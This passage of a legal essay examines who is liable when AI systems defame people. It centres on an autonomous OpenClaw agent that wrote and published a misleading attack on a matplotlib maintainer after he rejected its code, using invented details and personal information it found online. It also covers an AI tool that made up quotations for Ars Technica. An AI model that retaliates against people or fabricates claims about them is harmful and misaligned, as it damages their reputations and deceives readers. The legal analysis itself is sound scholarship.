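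The article attributed the rejection to ego, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information the agent had found online. A second post that day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed the agent's actions under the heading "Counterattack" and included "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. The agent later posted an apology but left the article up.

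Shambaugh answered on his own blog, and the story spread. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code from anyone. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its article but not to his reply or the full exchange on GitHub. He does not think these readers were foolish, because the article was well made and nobody can check every claim they read. The judge in *Walters* imagined a reader who stops to verify what an AI has written, but many of these readers seem not to have looked at the original exchange, even though it was only a click or two away.

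### What the operator said

Six days after the article appeared, the operator came forward and called the agent a kind of "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer that had come out about two weeks before the incident. The operator gave it a sealed-off virtual machine, its own accounts and a rotating set of models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything it did. The operator also told it to keep a blog, post there often and schedule its own work. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

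The operator denies having told the agent to attack Shambaugh and says "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting". Between those two denials, the operator's statement, as Shambaugh published it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, but an opposing lawyer would certainly ask about the sentence. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

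OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called the soul document. MJ Rathbun's described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, to champion free speech, not to be an "asshole", and not to leak private information. Everything else, according to the file, was "fair game". The file contains no instruction to attack anyone. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite this file, and the operator could not say when some of the combative lines were added. According to a passage of the statement quoted on Hacker News, the cause was "configuration drift" from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the operator had connected MJ Rathbun to early on.

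Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote the article without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the article eight hours into that stretch. Its posts also read quite differently from the operator's, which had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. But the operator is anonymous, outsiders have seen only the records on GitHub, and, as Willison notes, it is trivial to have such an agent do this on command.

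Shambaugh argues that the agent's degree of autonomy matters little, since easy, untraceable harassment is harmful either way. That may be right as a warning to the public, but autonomy would matter a great deal in court. Anyone who told the agent to write the article is its author in the ordinary sense, and what they knew would determine whether they acted with malice. If the agent wrote it unprompted, the case against the operator is that they were careless.

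### Ars Technica's invented quotations

On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica covered the affair and quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that someone at Ars had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page, much as ChatGPT had done with the link in *Walters*. The site retracted the story two days later. Its editor admitted in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, against the site's policy. The publisher then fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

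Shambaugh reproduces one invented quotation, in which he warns that agents can research people and publish stories about them at scale. He more or less believes that, so the quotation would make a poor defamation claim. The episode is more useful as an example of fault. Mark Walters lost on negligence partly because he had no evidence of what a careful publisher does. Ars, by contrast, had a written standard, and a reporter and an editor let the story through anyway. Someone suing over a more harmful invention could cite that standard as evidence of the care Ars should have taken.

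Shambaugh thinks accountability worked in the aftermath, since Ars corrected the record, the reporter apologized, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with. The agent also apologized, but the same software had written both the apology and the attack.

### Is the article defamatory?

Most of the article probably isn't defamatory, at least in America, for a reason unrelated to AI, although Shambaugh and some journalists call it that.

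The post's central factual claim is that the volunteer rejected the code because an AI had submitted it. A court could check that claim, and it is true, since he gave that reason when he closed the request. The agent also claimed to have found at least seven similar speed improvements that he had made to matplotlib himself, including one of 25%, which is less than the 36% gain he rejected. These are also factual claims, but an error in the numbers would hardly hurt anyone's reputation. The comparison is misleading, but it leads only to the conclusion that he applied a different rule to an AI, which he did openly.

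"Gatekeeping", "hypocrisy" and "prejudice" are judgments on that conduct, based on a dispute the reader could follow on GitHub. The remarks about ego and insecurity are closer to factual claims, because a person's motives are in some sense a matter of fact. American courts still tend to treat guesses about motive as opinion when the writer states the facts behind them. A German court might protect the article less. The Munich judges gave Google's AI-written opinion little weight because it expressed no person's conviction.

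That leaves the invented details, and Shambaugh would have to identify each one and prove that it was false, that it damaged his reputation, and that a human or a company was at fault for it. He could easily show that the article was published and that it was about him, since his name is in the title. He is probably a private person, because he was a volunteer who had not sought attention, so he would need to prove only negligence. A defendant might call him a limited-purpose public figure in the debate over AI contributions to open-source software, but applying a project's policy seems too little for that.

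The volunteer would have difficulty proving harm. He replied quickly, and he says that this has worked for now. jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) quotes his worry that an employer's chatbot might find the article while reviewing his job application and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. If that happened and he lost the job, he would have the kind of evidence Walters lacked. Until then, he fears future harm but lacks the actual injury he would need.

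The next agent may write something worse. If the article had falsely said that Shambaugh took bribes to approve code, that would clearly be a damaging statement of fact, and the outcome of the case would depend on who is legally responsible for it.

### The operator

The operator is the natural defendant because he or she created the accounts, told the agent to blog, and let it publish without asking for approval. Those facts might be enough for liability under the Hamburg court's reasoning in *Campact*, which made xAI answerable for an account it ran.

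American lawyers would probably think first of the law of agency, which covers a person (the agent) who acts for another (the principal) with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. An employee is the usual example. When a reporter libels someone in an article, the newspaper is liable even if its owner was careful, because writing articles is the reporter's job. In *Stratton Oakmont*, the court treated the leader of a Prodigy bulletin board as Prodigy's agent because Prodigy kept so much control over him.

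A software agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent has to be a person. Whether an AI could ever become one is a separate question. Courts have generally treated a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, which makes it easier to say that the operator published the article. But it also makes fault harder to prove. An employer can be liable for what an employee knew or intended while doing the job, whereas a program has no knowledge or intent to attribute to its operator. A plaintiff who is a public figure would therefore need to prove that the operator acted with actual malice.

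Negligent supervision, by contrast, makes employers liable for their own carelessness, such as keeping on a driver they know to be drunk at work. The plaintiff usually has to show that the employer knew, or should have known, that this particular employee was likely to do harm. A program is not an employee, so a court may well call the claim simple negligence, but it would ask much the same questions, namely whether the operator had reason to expect an attack on a real person and what a careful operator would have done.

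The defense has a decent answer to the first of these. Shambaugh describes the incident as the first of its kind and thinks the soul document is remarkable mainly for being so ordinary. It told the agent not to be an asshole. But it also told the agent to push back and not to stand down, and the operator gave the agent a public blog and a standing order not to ask. Even without foreseeing this article, an operator could see that an agent set up like that might sooner or later write something false about somebody who got in its way. I expect a jury would find that argument persuasive if the falsehood were the bribery story, and less so for a rant about gatekeeping.

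The operator may face more legal risk for the days after publication than for the publication itself. Under the Restatement, a person who knows that defamatory material is displayed on property they control, and unreasonably fails to remove it, can be liable for its continued publication. The classic example is graffiti on a wall, and courts might hesitate to apply the rule to a blog. But the operator knew of the negative reaction, could have taken the article down, and responded with a remark about professionalism. Whether that means the operator knew of a falsehood depends on what the agent's messages said.

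The case therefore depends on records that only the operator holds: the messages to the agent, the successive versions of the soul document and the activity logs. The plaintiff would have to identify the operator before asking for them.

The agent also posted a view on this. In a GitHub comment, it argued that a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little with an autonomous agent except add a note to its instructions. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight. The argument is also wrong, because an operator can require approval for every post or switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by his fourth post the account was no longer active.

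### What the Ninth Circuit decided about agents

The closest thing to appellate guidance comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI was not welcome, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated it on 4 August.

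The law punishes "whoever" intentionally gets into a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They then had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer was accessing Amazon's computers. When a customer asks for a product, the assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the customer's own computer communicates with Amazon, and the judges concluded that the customer is the one accessing it. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws narrowly, because Amazon's theory could have made criminals of ordinary users (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

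This reasoning suggests that MJ Rathbun's operator published the post. The agent ran on a machine the operator controlled and posted through accounts set up for it. Like Perplexity, the model companies sent text back to a customer's computer, which then acted on it.

The comparison weakens on the question of user direction. The judges noted that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs the user's direction, according to the excerpt published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). A customer who asks that assistant for a lamp gets a lamp, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator asked for code fixes and frequent blogging and got an attack on a stranger. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the opinion leaves room for a different result where an agent has more autonomy or the company keeps more control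 over it. Those changes may have different effects, because more control brings the company closer to the act, while more autonomy takes the user further from it without bringing anyone else closer. If courts excuse the user for that reason, an agent's victims could be worse off the less its owner watches it.

Defamation also differs because a single libel can have several publishers, whereas the judges were looking for the one who accessed a computer. A reporter, an editor and a newspaper may all be liable for the same article, so showing that the operator published a libel would not clear anyone else. Lenity has no role in an ordinary civil claim for damages either. The panel was ruling on a preliminary injunction and said that it was not addressing tort claims, which include defamation. The fairly modest point that carries over is that an appeals court looked for a person behind the software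 and looked first at who had given it the task.

### The companies whose models wrote the text

Unless Shambaugh's 5% possibility is true, a language model composed every sentence of the article. The company that made the model therefore contributed more to the words than Perplexity did to a purchase, or than a word processor's maker does to a letter. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when someone asks through their websites. A plaintiff could argue that a company able to build in that refusal was careless if the same model wrote one when an agent program called it.

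In commentary on the *Perplexity* ruling, law professor Eric Goldman discusses a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against the maker of software that ticket brokers used to buy up seats. He has always thought the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from its maker. A model company also provides continuing help, since the agent can't write anything without it.

The company would reply that it never saw an attack being planned. The model may have received a soul document, some GitHub pages and a general instruction to blog about the day's work, which is very different from a request to "write a hit piece". The operator had also spread the work among several companies. And in *Walters*, general knowledge that a model makes things up was not enough to show negligence or malice.

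A plaintiff would first have to learn which model wrote the article, from the operator's records or a company's. If the model had downloadable weights and ran on the operator's own hardware, no company was involved when it wrote the article. Shambaugh expects more agents of that kind. If a company was involved, the plaintiff would then want to know what it had already heard about agents attacking people. In February 2026, the company could plausibly have said it had heard of no such attacks. Anyone sued over a similar article today would find that harder to claim, though knowing about one notorious incident is very different from receiving the warnings that Robby Starbuck says he gave Google about himself.

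### The makers of OpenClaw

OpenClaw's standard soul document tells an agent "You're becoming someone" and that the file is its own "to evolve". It also encourages the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. Combined with the power to publish, this supports a fair argument for negligent design, because the makers let a program rewrite its own instructions and act on them in public with no person in between. Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at the security firm Aikido, who thinks OpenClaw is useful only when it is dangerous. She meant this as a warning to users, but the makers could use it as a defense, since a plaintiff who challenges a design usually has to propose a safer one that still does the job. One plausible candidate is to require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person, which would still let it fix code.

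On the other hand, the makers supplied a tool and a template, and the operator decided how to use them. The makers did not run this agent, and they did not write its most combative lines unless those lines were based on the template. American product liability law developed mainly around physical injuries, and courts have been wary of extending it to words.

The file's history would matter most for judging the makers. "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like something a human typed in a hurry, and if the operator also wrote "Don't stand down", much of the blame moves from the makers to the operator. If the agent added that line by itself after time on Moltbook, the self-editing feature did what its critics fear. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two, and the operator does not seem to have kept track of who wrote which lines.

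### GitHub

GitHub hosted both the closed request and the agent's blog, and could have deleted the article. An argument that GitHub was liable would start with a complaint it had ignored, but Section 230 would be an early obstacle because GitHub did not write the article. Shambaugh made no such complaint. He asked GitHub's staff to keep the account up as a public record.

GitHub may matter more as a source of information about who ran the agent. A person defamed by an anonymous account can usually sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the host to hand over its information about the account, although judges often want to see first that the claim has some merit. Shambaugh would then have to address whether the post was opinion before he knew whom he was suing. The agent also had its own accounts, so GitHub's records might lead only to an email address created for it.

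Shambaugh says he found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He mentions no lawsuit in his follow-up posts. He has asked instead for rules that would make agents identifiable, link them to the people who run them, and require platforms to enforce that link.

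## Can the AI itself be the speaker?

MJ Rathbun may have been a speaker in the everyday sense, since no person chose a word of the article about Scott Shambaugh if the operator's account is true. But an AI cannot yet answer in court for what it has posted, because a defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organization, such as a company, that can own property and owe debts. *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026) states that under Canadian law AI agents are not legal persons and cannot compensate the people they have wronged. Somebody else therefore has to answer for the words, and lawyers disagree about who and why.

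### Businesses that blamed the chatbot

Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare after booking. Staff later said they could not, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

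In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected what it said was in effect Air Canada's argument, that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, like any static page. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*.

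The phrase "separate legal entity" in *Moffatt* was the tribunal's, although people often cite the case as one in which an airline claimed that its chatbot was a person. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its representatives told customers, which is an odder claim because companies usually are. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) adds that apparently nobody gave evidence about what the chatbot was or who had designed it. The tribunal never had to deal with a serious argument that the software had acted by itself.

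The German beauty company Aesthetify made that argument two years later. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. Two more answers gave the doctors specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under the law against misleading advertising and has published the judgment.

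Aesthetify told the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decided what it said. Nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. An outside firm had built the chatbot using only the company's own texts, which were correct.

On 12 May 2026 the judges held that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct, even though no person had decided on any particular answer, because the company had decided to use the chatbot and could set its limits. Their best evidence was that Aesthetify easily had the chatbot changed after the complaint, adding an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The judges relied on a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice about software that assembled contracts from customers'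 entries, also without a human decision in each case. They acknowledged that people had written that software's building blocks in advance, which may not be true of a chatbot's sentences, but they did not think this changed the result.

This reasoning addresses autonomy directly and would apply to a public account at least as well as to a chatbot. MJ Rathbun's operator and xAI could both change the instructions and add filters. If a defendant disputed having control, American courts could also consider such a fix as evidence of it.

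DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the two cases as early signs that judges will apply the usual liability rules to chatbots. That is probably right, though both chatbots were describing their own company's services to its customers, who would naturally take the statements as the company's. A false accusation against a stranger is a harder case, at least in America, where the plaintiff must also prove fault. Reingold and his colleagues note that plaintiffs in Canada need not show carelessness or an intention to harm, and they think a court could extend *Moffatt* to defamation by autonomous agents. The Hamm ruling was not final in June, according to CMS, and the Federal Court of Justice may still take a different view.

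### The company's speech or the user's

American lawyers have argued about whose speech AI output is mostly because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. The answer affects defamation cases because the actual malice rule is a First Amendment protection. If an AI's posts are not protected speech, a senator might have to prove no more than our accountant would, and a state might be free to hold the defendant liable without fault.

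One view is that the company is speaking. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) compares an AI company to someone who founds a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. The founder hires reporters, and the AI company selects training data and corrects the model with human feedback. *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (James Madison Institute, 2025) goes further and treats the AI company's choices as expressive in themselves. A company that accepts the newspaper comparison also accepts a newspaper's liability for libel.

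Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, does not think the comparison with video games works. A game's designer may have a story to tell, whereas the makers of a general-purpose model want it to be able to produce almost anything, including opinions they would reject. In his view, a model's output expresses its makers' thoughts no more than a child's remarks express her parents' thoughts. Volokh and colleagues partly concede the point. They find it hard to say whether an output is the company's speech when nobody there could have predicted it, but they think a model may well convey the speech of people who have carefully shaped it to reflect their own views.

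By that standard, an AI account that posts publicly may be closer to its operator's voice than a general chatbot is to its developer's. xAI wrote instructions for @grok about which viewpoints to distrust and how to talk to people. xAI could cite those instructions to fight government censorship of the account, but plaintiffs could also cite them against xAI.

Others regard the output as the user's speech, made with a tool. Salib attributes this view to the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2023 that a ban on material someone creates with AI restricts a person, regardless of what generated the text. Volokh and his colleagues similarly compare AI to a video camera. The camera has no rights, but courts protect filming the police in public because the person filming can show the recording to others.

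Salib replies that people prompt a model to get something they had not thought of, and that its answer to a question is no more the asker's speech than a human's answer would be. He accepts that a writer who puts the model's paragraph into her own article adopts it as her own speech at that point. That seems the right place to draw the line, and it matches how Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would treat liability. They would apply the ordinary rules of defamation to a person who publishes what a model wrote, and would find actual malice if that person designed the prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, whether true or not.

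Calling the AI a tool makes sense when a politician posts an AI-written speech under his own name. The description fits @grok poorly, because the user supplies only the question and a company's account publishes the answer. It also helps little with MJ Rathbun, whose operator denies asking for the article.

### Nobody's speech

Salib concludes that no one with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a model generates text. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reach the same result on different grounds. They argue that speech requires intention, which today's models lack, so users cannot claim a free speech right to receive the output. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares the model to a tree falling in a forest, which does not become a speaker just because somebody hears the crash.

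This argument is weakest when it comes to listeners. Volokh and his colleagues point out that American courts have protected the right to receive foreign governments' propaganda, and that nobody doubts the right to read Aristotle, although dead authors have no constitutional rights. If a state banned AI output that criticized the government, it would be strange to say that the First Amendment was irrelevant because a machine had written the criticism. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) also relies partly on listeners in arguing that the First Amendment covers AI-generated content.

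Salib's disagreement is narrower than his title suggests, since he accepts that listeners have an interest. He would protect that interest as courts protect activities and tools that help people speak, using less demanding tests than they apply to restrictions on speech itself. On his view, a state would still face a constitutional challenge if it banned critical output, but it would have more room to regulate dangerous or false output.

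Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered the question in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company, whose app lets people talk with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of them and died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its characters wrote. Conway allowed it to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations.

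Conway only declined to decide, on an early motion, that AI output was speech, though commentators sometimes treat this as a ruling that it is not. Other judges need not follow her. The case also concerned a design that allegedly harmed a user, whereas a defamation claim is about the falsehood of particular words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. The First Amendment question has also come up in a case against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company.

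If the output is nobody's speech, harm from it looks more like harm from a faulty product. Nina Brown, a law professor, proposed treating it that way in 2023 because defamation law requires a state of mind that is hard to assign to a chatbot or its developers, according to her introduction, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bots Behaving Badly*. She argues that a model could have a design defect if its design made defamatory statements likely. Her examples include training on data full of falsehoods, preferring sensational content to accurate content, and failing to test the system, according to law scholar Margot Kaminski's 2024 review of the article for Jotwell.

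Ayres and Balkin also think a model should be compared to a defectively designed product, not a careless journalist, because it does not investigate its sources before publishing. Different companies may train a model, adapt it and offer it to the public, and each would owe the care appropriate to its role. A warning would not excuse careless design. That conflicts with *Walters*, where the judge counted OpenAI's warnings as part of its reasonable care.

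The main attraction of the product approach is that no one has to decide who was speaking. However, judges and juries must decide which designs were feasible. *Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023), which itself borrows from product law, lists this among the substantial drawbacks of allowing such claims. Plaintiffs would usually need an expert to show that a design was feasible, and Mark Walters had none.

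### The AI as a speaker with rights

Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that nothing in existing law rules out First Amendment rights for sufficiently advanced AI. They reasoned that an AI could add to public debate and help people find the truth, and that if it had desires or emotions, its autonomy might matter morally.

Salib, who summarizes their argument, thinks they described the technology correctly but misread the law. He writes that all of these things are already true of Belgians, and Belgians in Belgium have no First Amendment rights. The one federal appeals court to consider an animal's right to free speech ruled in 1983 that a talking cat called Blackie was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. Salib also asks whether, since people can copy an AI at almost no cost, an identical copy could bring a free speech case again after the first copy lost it.

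His argument is about rights and leaves open whether an AI can be a speaker in the ordinary sense, though he accepts that some output may communicate the AI's own message. Recognizing the AI as the speaker would still do little for a person it had defamed, because the AI has no money to pay damages. It might also help the operator, who could then say that the AI wrote the post.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would let courts use a list of factors to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate the question of who has rights from how the law assigns intent and responsibility. Responsibility could then fall on the developer, the company that deploys the system or the user.

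### What did the speaker know?

All four positions face the same problem when a public figure sues, as in *Starbuck*. The plaintiff must prove that a person acted with actual malice, but a person who didn't read the post before it was published wouldn't have known it was false.

Volokh would look for the company's knowledge after someone complains. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, his interest in the subject began in March 2023, when ChatGPT falsely claimed that a public figure, whom he calls R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and supported the claim with an invented Reuters quotation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* excerpts a draft of his article, in which he accepts that a company is very unlikely to know, when it designs a model, that the model will defame a particular person. Once R.R.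 writes in, somebody at the company knows the statement is false. The company could then add software that checks the model's output against a table of assertions it has learned are false. If it does not take reasonable steps, it keeps communicating a statement it knows is false.

Volokh supports this "notice-and-blocking" approach with a 1989 Supreme Court case in which a newspaper's staff had not listened to tapes that could have cleared the man they were accusing. The Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth could amount to actual malice. He admits that a filter would miss some reworded accusations and block some harmless mentions of the person.

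This gives companies a clear duty and doesn't depend on theories about machine minds, but it does nothing for the first person harmed. That gap matters more on a social network than in a private chat, because thousands of people may read an accusation before its target hears of it. Volokh would let private individuals sue for negligence without first sending a complaint, but public figures would need to show that the company had notice.

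Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for a person who had the required knowledge. Courts already judge people by what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they were thinking, and sometimes presume that people intend the consequences of their actions. Where the law requires knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed and used the program had acted reasonably. This would in effect abolish the actual malice rule for AI output, so Mark Walters would have had to prove only negligence.

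They justify the change by the rule's purpose. Actual malice protects people who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. A program has no such fear, but the company that runs it may well. The company could make its model refuse questions about politicians, and voters would lose the accurate answers along with the false ones. Kaminski also doubts that the Supreme Court would accept a product-based way around actual malice. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Court required proof of what the speaker understood so that the law would not deter lawful speech. She still sees some room in that reasoning for a different standard.

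The worry that liability will lead an AI to stay silent is weaker for an account that posts unasked, because holding back a post about a senator leaves nobody's question unanswered, as a chatbot's refusal to discuss her would. A court might therefore accept a stricter standard for unprompted accusations even if it kept actual malice for chatbots. No American court has drawn that distinction.

A model's retraction of an accusation is poor evidence that the model "knew" anything. Volokh asked GPT-4 for law professors who had been convicted of crimes, and the list included one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations. When he asked for more detail, it replied that there had been no such allegations, as he recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A reporter who withdrew an accusation at the first question would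 look reckless, but models also withdraw true statements when users press them. The retraction is better evidence that a second check might have caught the error, which bears on whether the company took enough care.

### Delaware's plan for companies that run themselves

A legislature could create a legal person even if courts will not. According to Claims Journal, Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 for a new legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. More than half of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the structure could spread quickly.

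If an AIC worked like an ordinary corporation, a person it defamed could sue it in its own name. That would help in a case like Shambaugh's, because a registered company is easier to find than an anonymous operator. But a corporation's owners are not usually liable for its debts, so someone could set up an AIC with little money, let it run an account, and leave the people it defamed with a judgment they could not collect. Requiring the company to carry insurance, or making its founders liable for its posts, would reduce that risk.

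Proving fault could be harder still. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, 2026). She considers personhood neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. An AIC might have no human officeholders. Robby Starbuck can at least argue that Google's legal department read his letters, but if software opened an AIC's mail, a court would have to decide whether the company knew what the letters said.

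Salib, by contrast, argues that corporations have free speech rights only because the people in them do. An AIC whose posts expressed no person's views might then have no First Amendment defense of its own, and a state could perhaps make it pay for a false accusation without proof of fault. Volokh and his colleagues would answer that its readers still have First Amendment rights.

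## Section 230: does platform immunity cover text written by a machine?

Even if a court decides that a company must answer for what its AI wrote, an American defendant can still invoke Section 230 and argue that someone else provided the words. As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have held that the statute protects a company from a claim over text its own AI wrote, and no appeals court has ruled on the question. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, knew of no such extension of the law in February, and Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still treated the question as undecided in August. Two California trial judges have let claims against Meta proceed because its AI tools allegedly helped write fraudulent ads.

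### What a defendant has to show

To get immunity under Section 230, a defendant has to prove all three of the following: it provides an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else (Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

The requirement of an online service is usually easy to meet. X and GitHub clearly qualify, and a chatbot that many people reach through one company's servers probably does too. The statute's definition also includes makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds rather like what an AI does when it summarizes text. The protection covers users of such a service as well, so the operator of a social media account can invoke it.

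A defamation claim nearly always treats the defendant as a publisher, because publication is one of its elements. Whether Section 230 bars a defamation suit over a false AI post therefore depends almost entirely on whether someone other than the defendant provided the false information. Other claims may not treat the defendant as a publisher. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that many early chatbot suits, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, challenge the product's design, and that judges have let some of them proceed without discussing Section 230.

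### Zeran and the end of liability after notice

The answer matters because *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a Fourth Circuit decision, held that Section 230 protects a host even after it receives a complaint. Chief Judge Wilkinson worried that, without this protection, a service with millions of users would have to investigate every complaint quickly, and deleting the post would always be the safer choice. Anyone who disliked a post could then get it removed by calling it defamatory. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that courts had read too much into the statute, since the common law had long distinguished publishers from distributors and Congress had mentioned only publishers. He made the argument in a statement accompanying the Supreme Court's refusal to hear another case, so it did not change the law.

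Under *Zeran*, Section 230 does not allow liability after notice, the rule that applies to booksellers and, in a similar form, to hosts under European law. If a chatbot's output counts as somebody else's information, Google could ignore any number of letters from Robby Starbuck without becoming liable. But Section 230 does not protect Google if the output is its own, and the letters then become evidence of actual malice. Eugene Volokh's proposal that companies should block specific falsehoods once someone complains therefore works only if Section 230 does not apply.

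### Who helped to make it unlawful?

Roommates.com, a site that matched people who wanted to share a home, required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and built their profiles from the answers. Fair housing groups said that this broke housing discrimination laws, and the site replied that its users had supplied the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a site helps to "develop" content, and so loses its protection, when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by forcing users to answer the questions.

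The site kept its protection for a box headed "Additional Comments", where users could write what they liked. Villanueva (2026), in the Lawfare article *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, stresses that the prompt for this box was generic and did not push anyone towards illegal content. A site can therefore be immune for only part of a page.

The judges illustrated the test with an example that suits AI summaries well. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps the immunity, but one who removes the word "not" from a message stating that someone did not steal a work of art loses it, because the edit made the message libelous.

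The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, reached a similar conclusion in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022). The defendant collected criminal records from courts and sold them for background checks. According to the plaintiffs, it made the reports inaccurate by removing details and adding its own short summaries. The court held that Section 230 did not bar claims over errors that the company's own processing had allegedly produced, even though the company had not invented the underlying records. A California judge took much the same view of a data company's consumer profiles in *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* on Eric Goldman's blog.

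Wolf River Electric's complaint fits this pattern. The pages Google cited were other people's information, but the company says none of them linked it to the attorney general's lawsuit.

### The ads that Meta's AI wrote

The closest thing to a ruling on generated text is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, decided by Chief Judge Richard Seeborg in the Northern District of California on 24 March 2026. The plaintiffs had bought nearly worthless shares in a Chinese education company after ads on Facebook and Instagram drew them into WhatsApp groups run by scammers. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that uses generative AI to rewrite an ad's text and images to get more people to respond. In their complaint, they counted at least 86 versions of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst at Bank of America.

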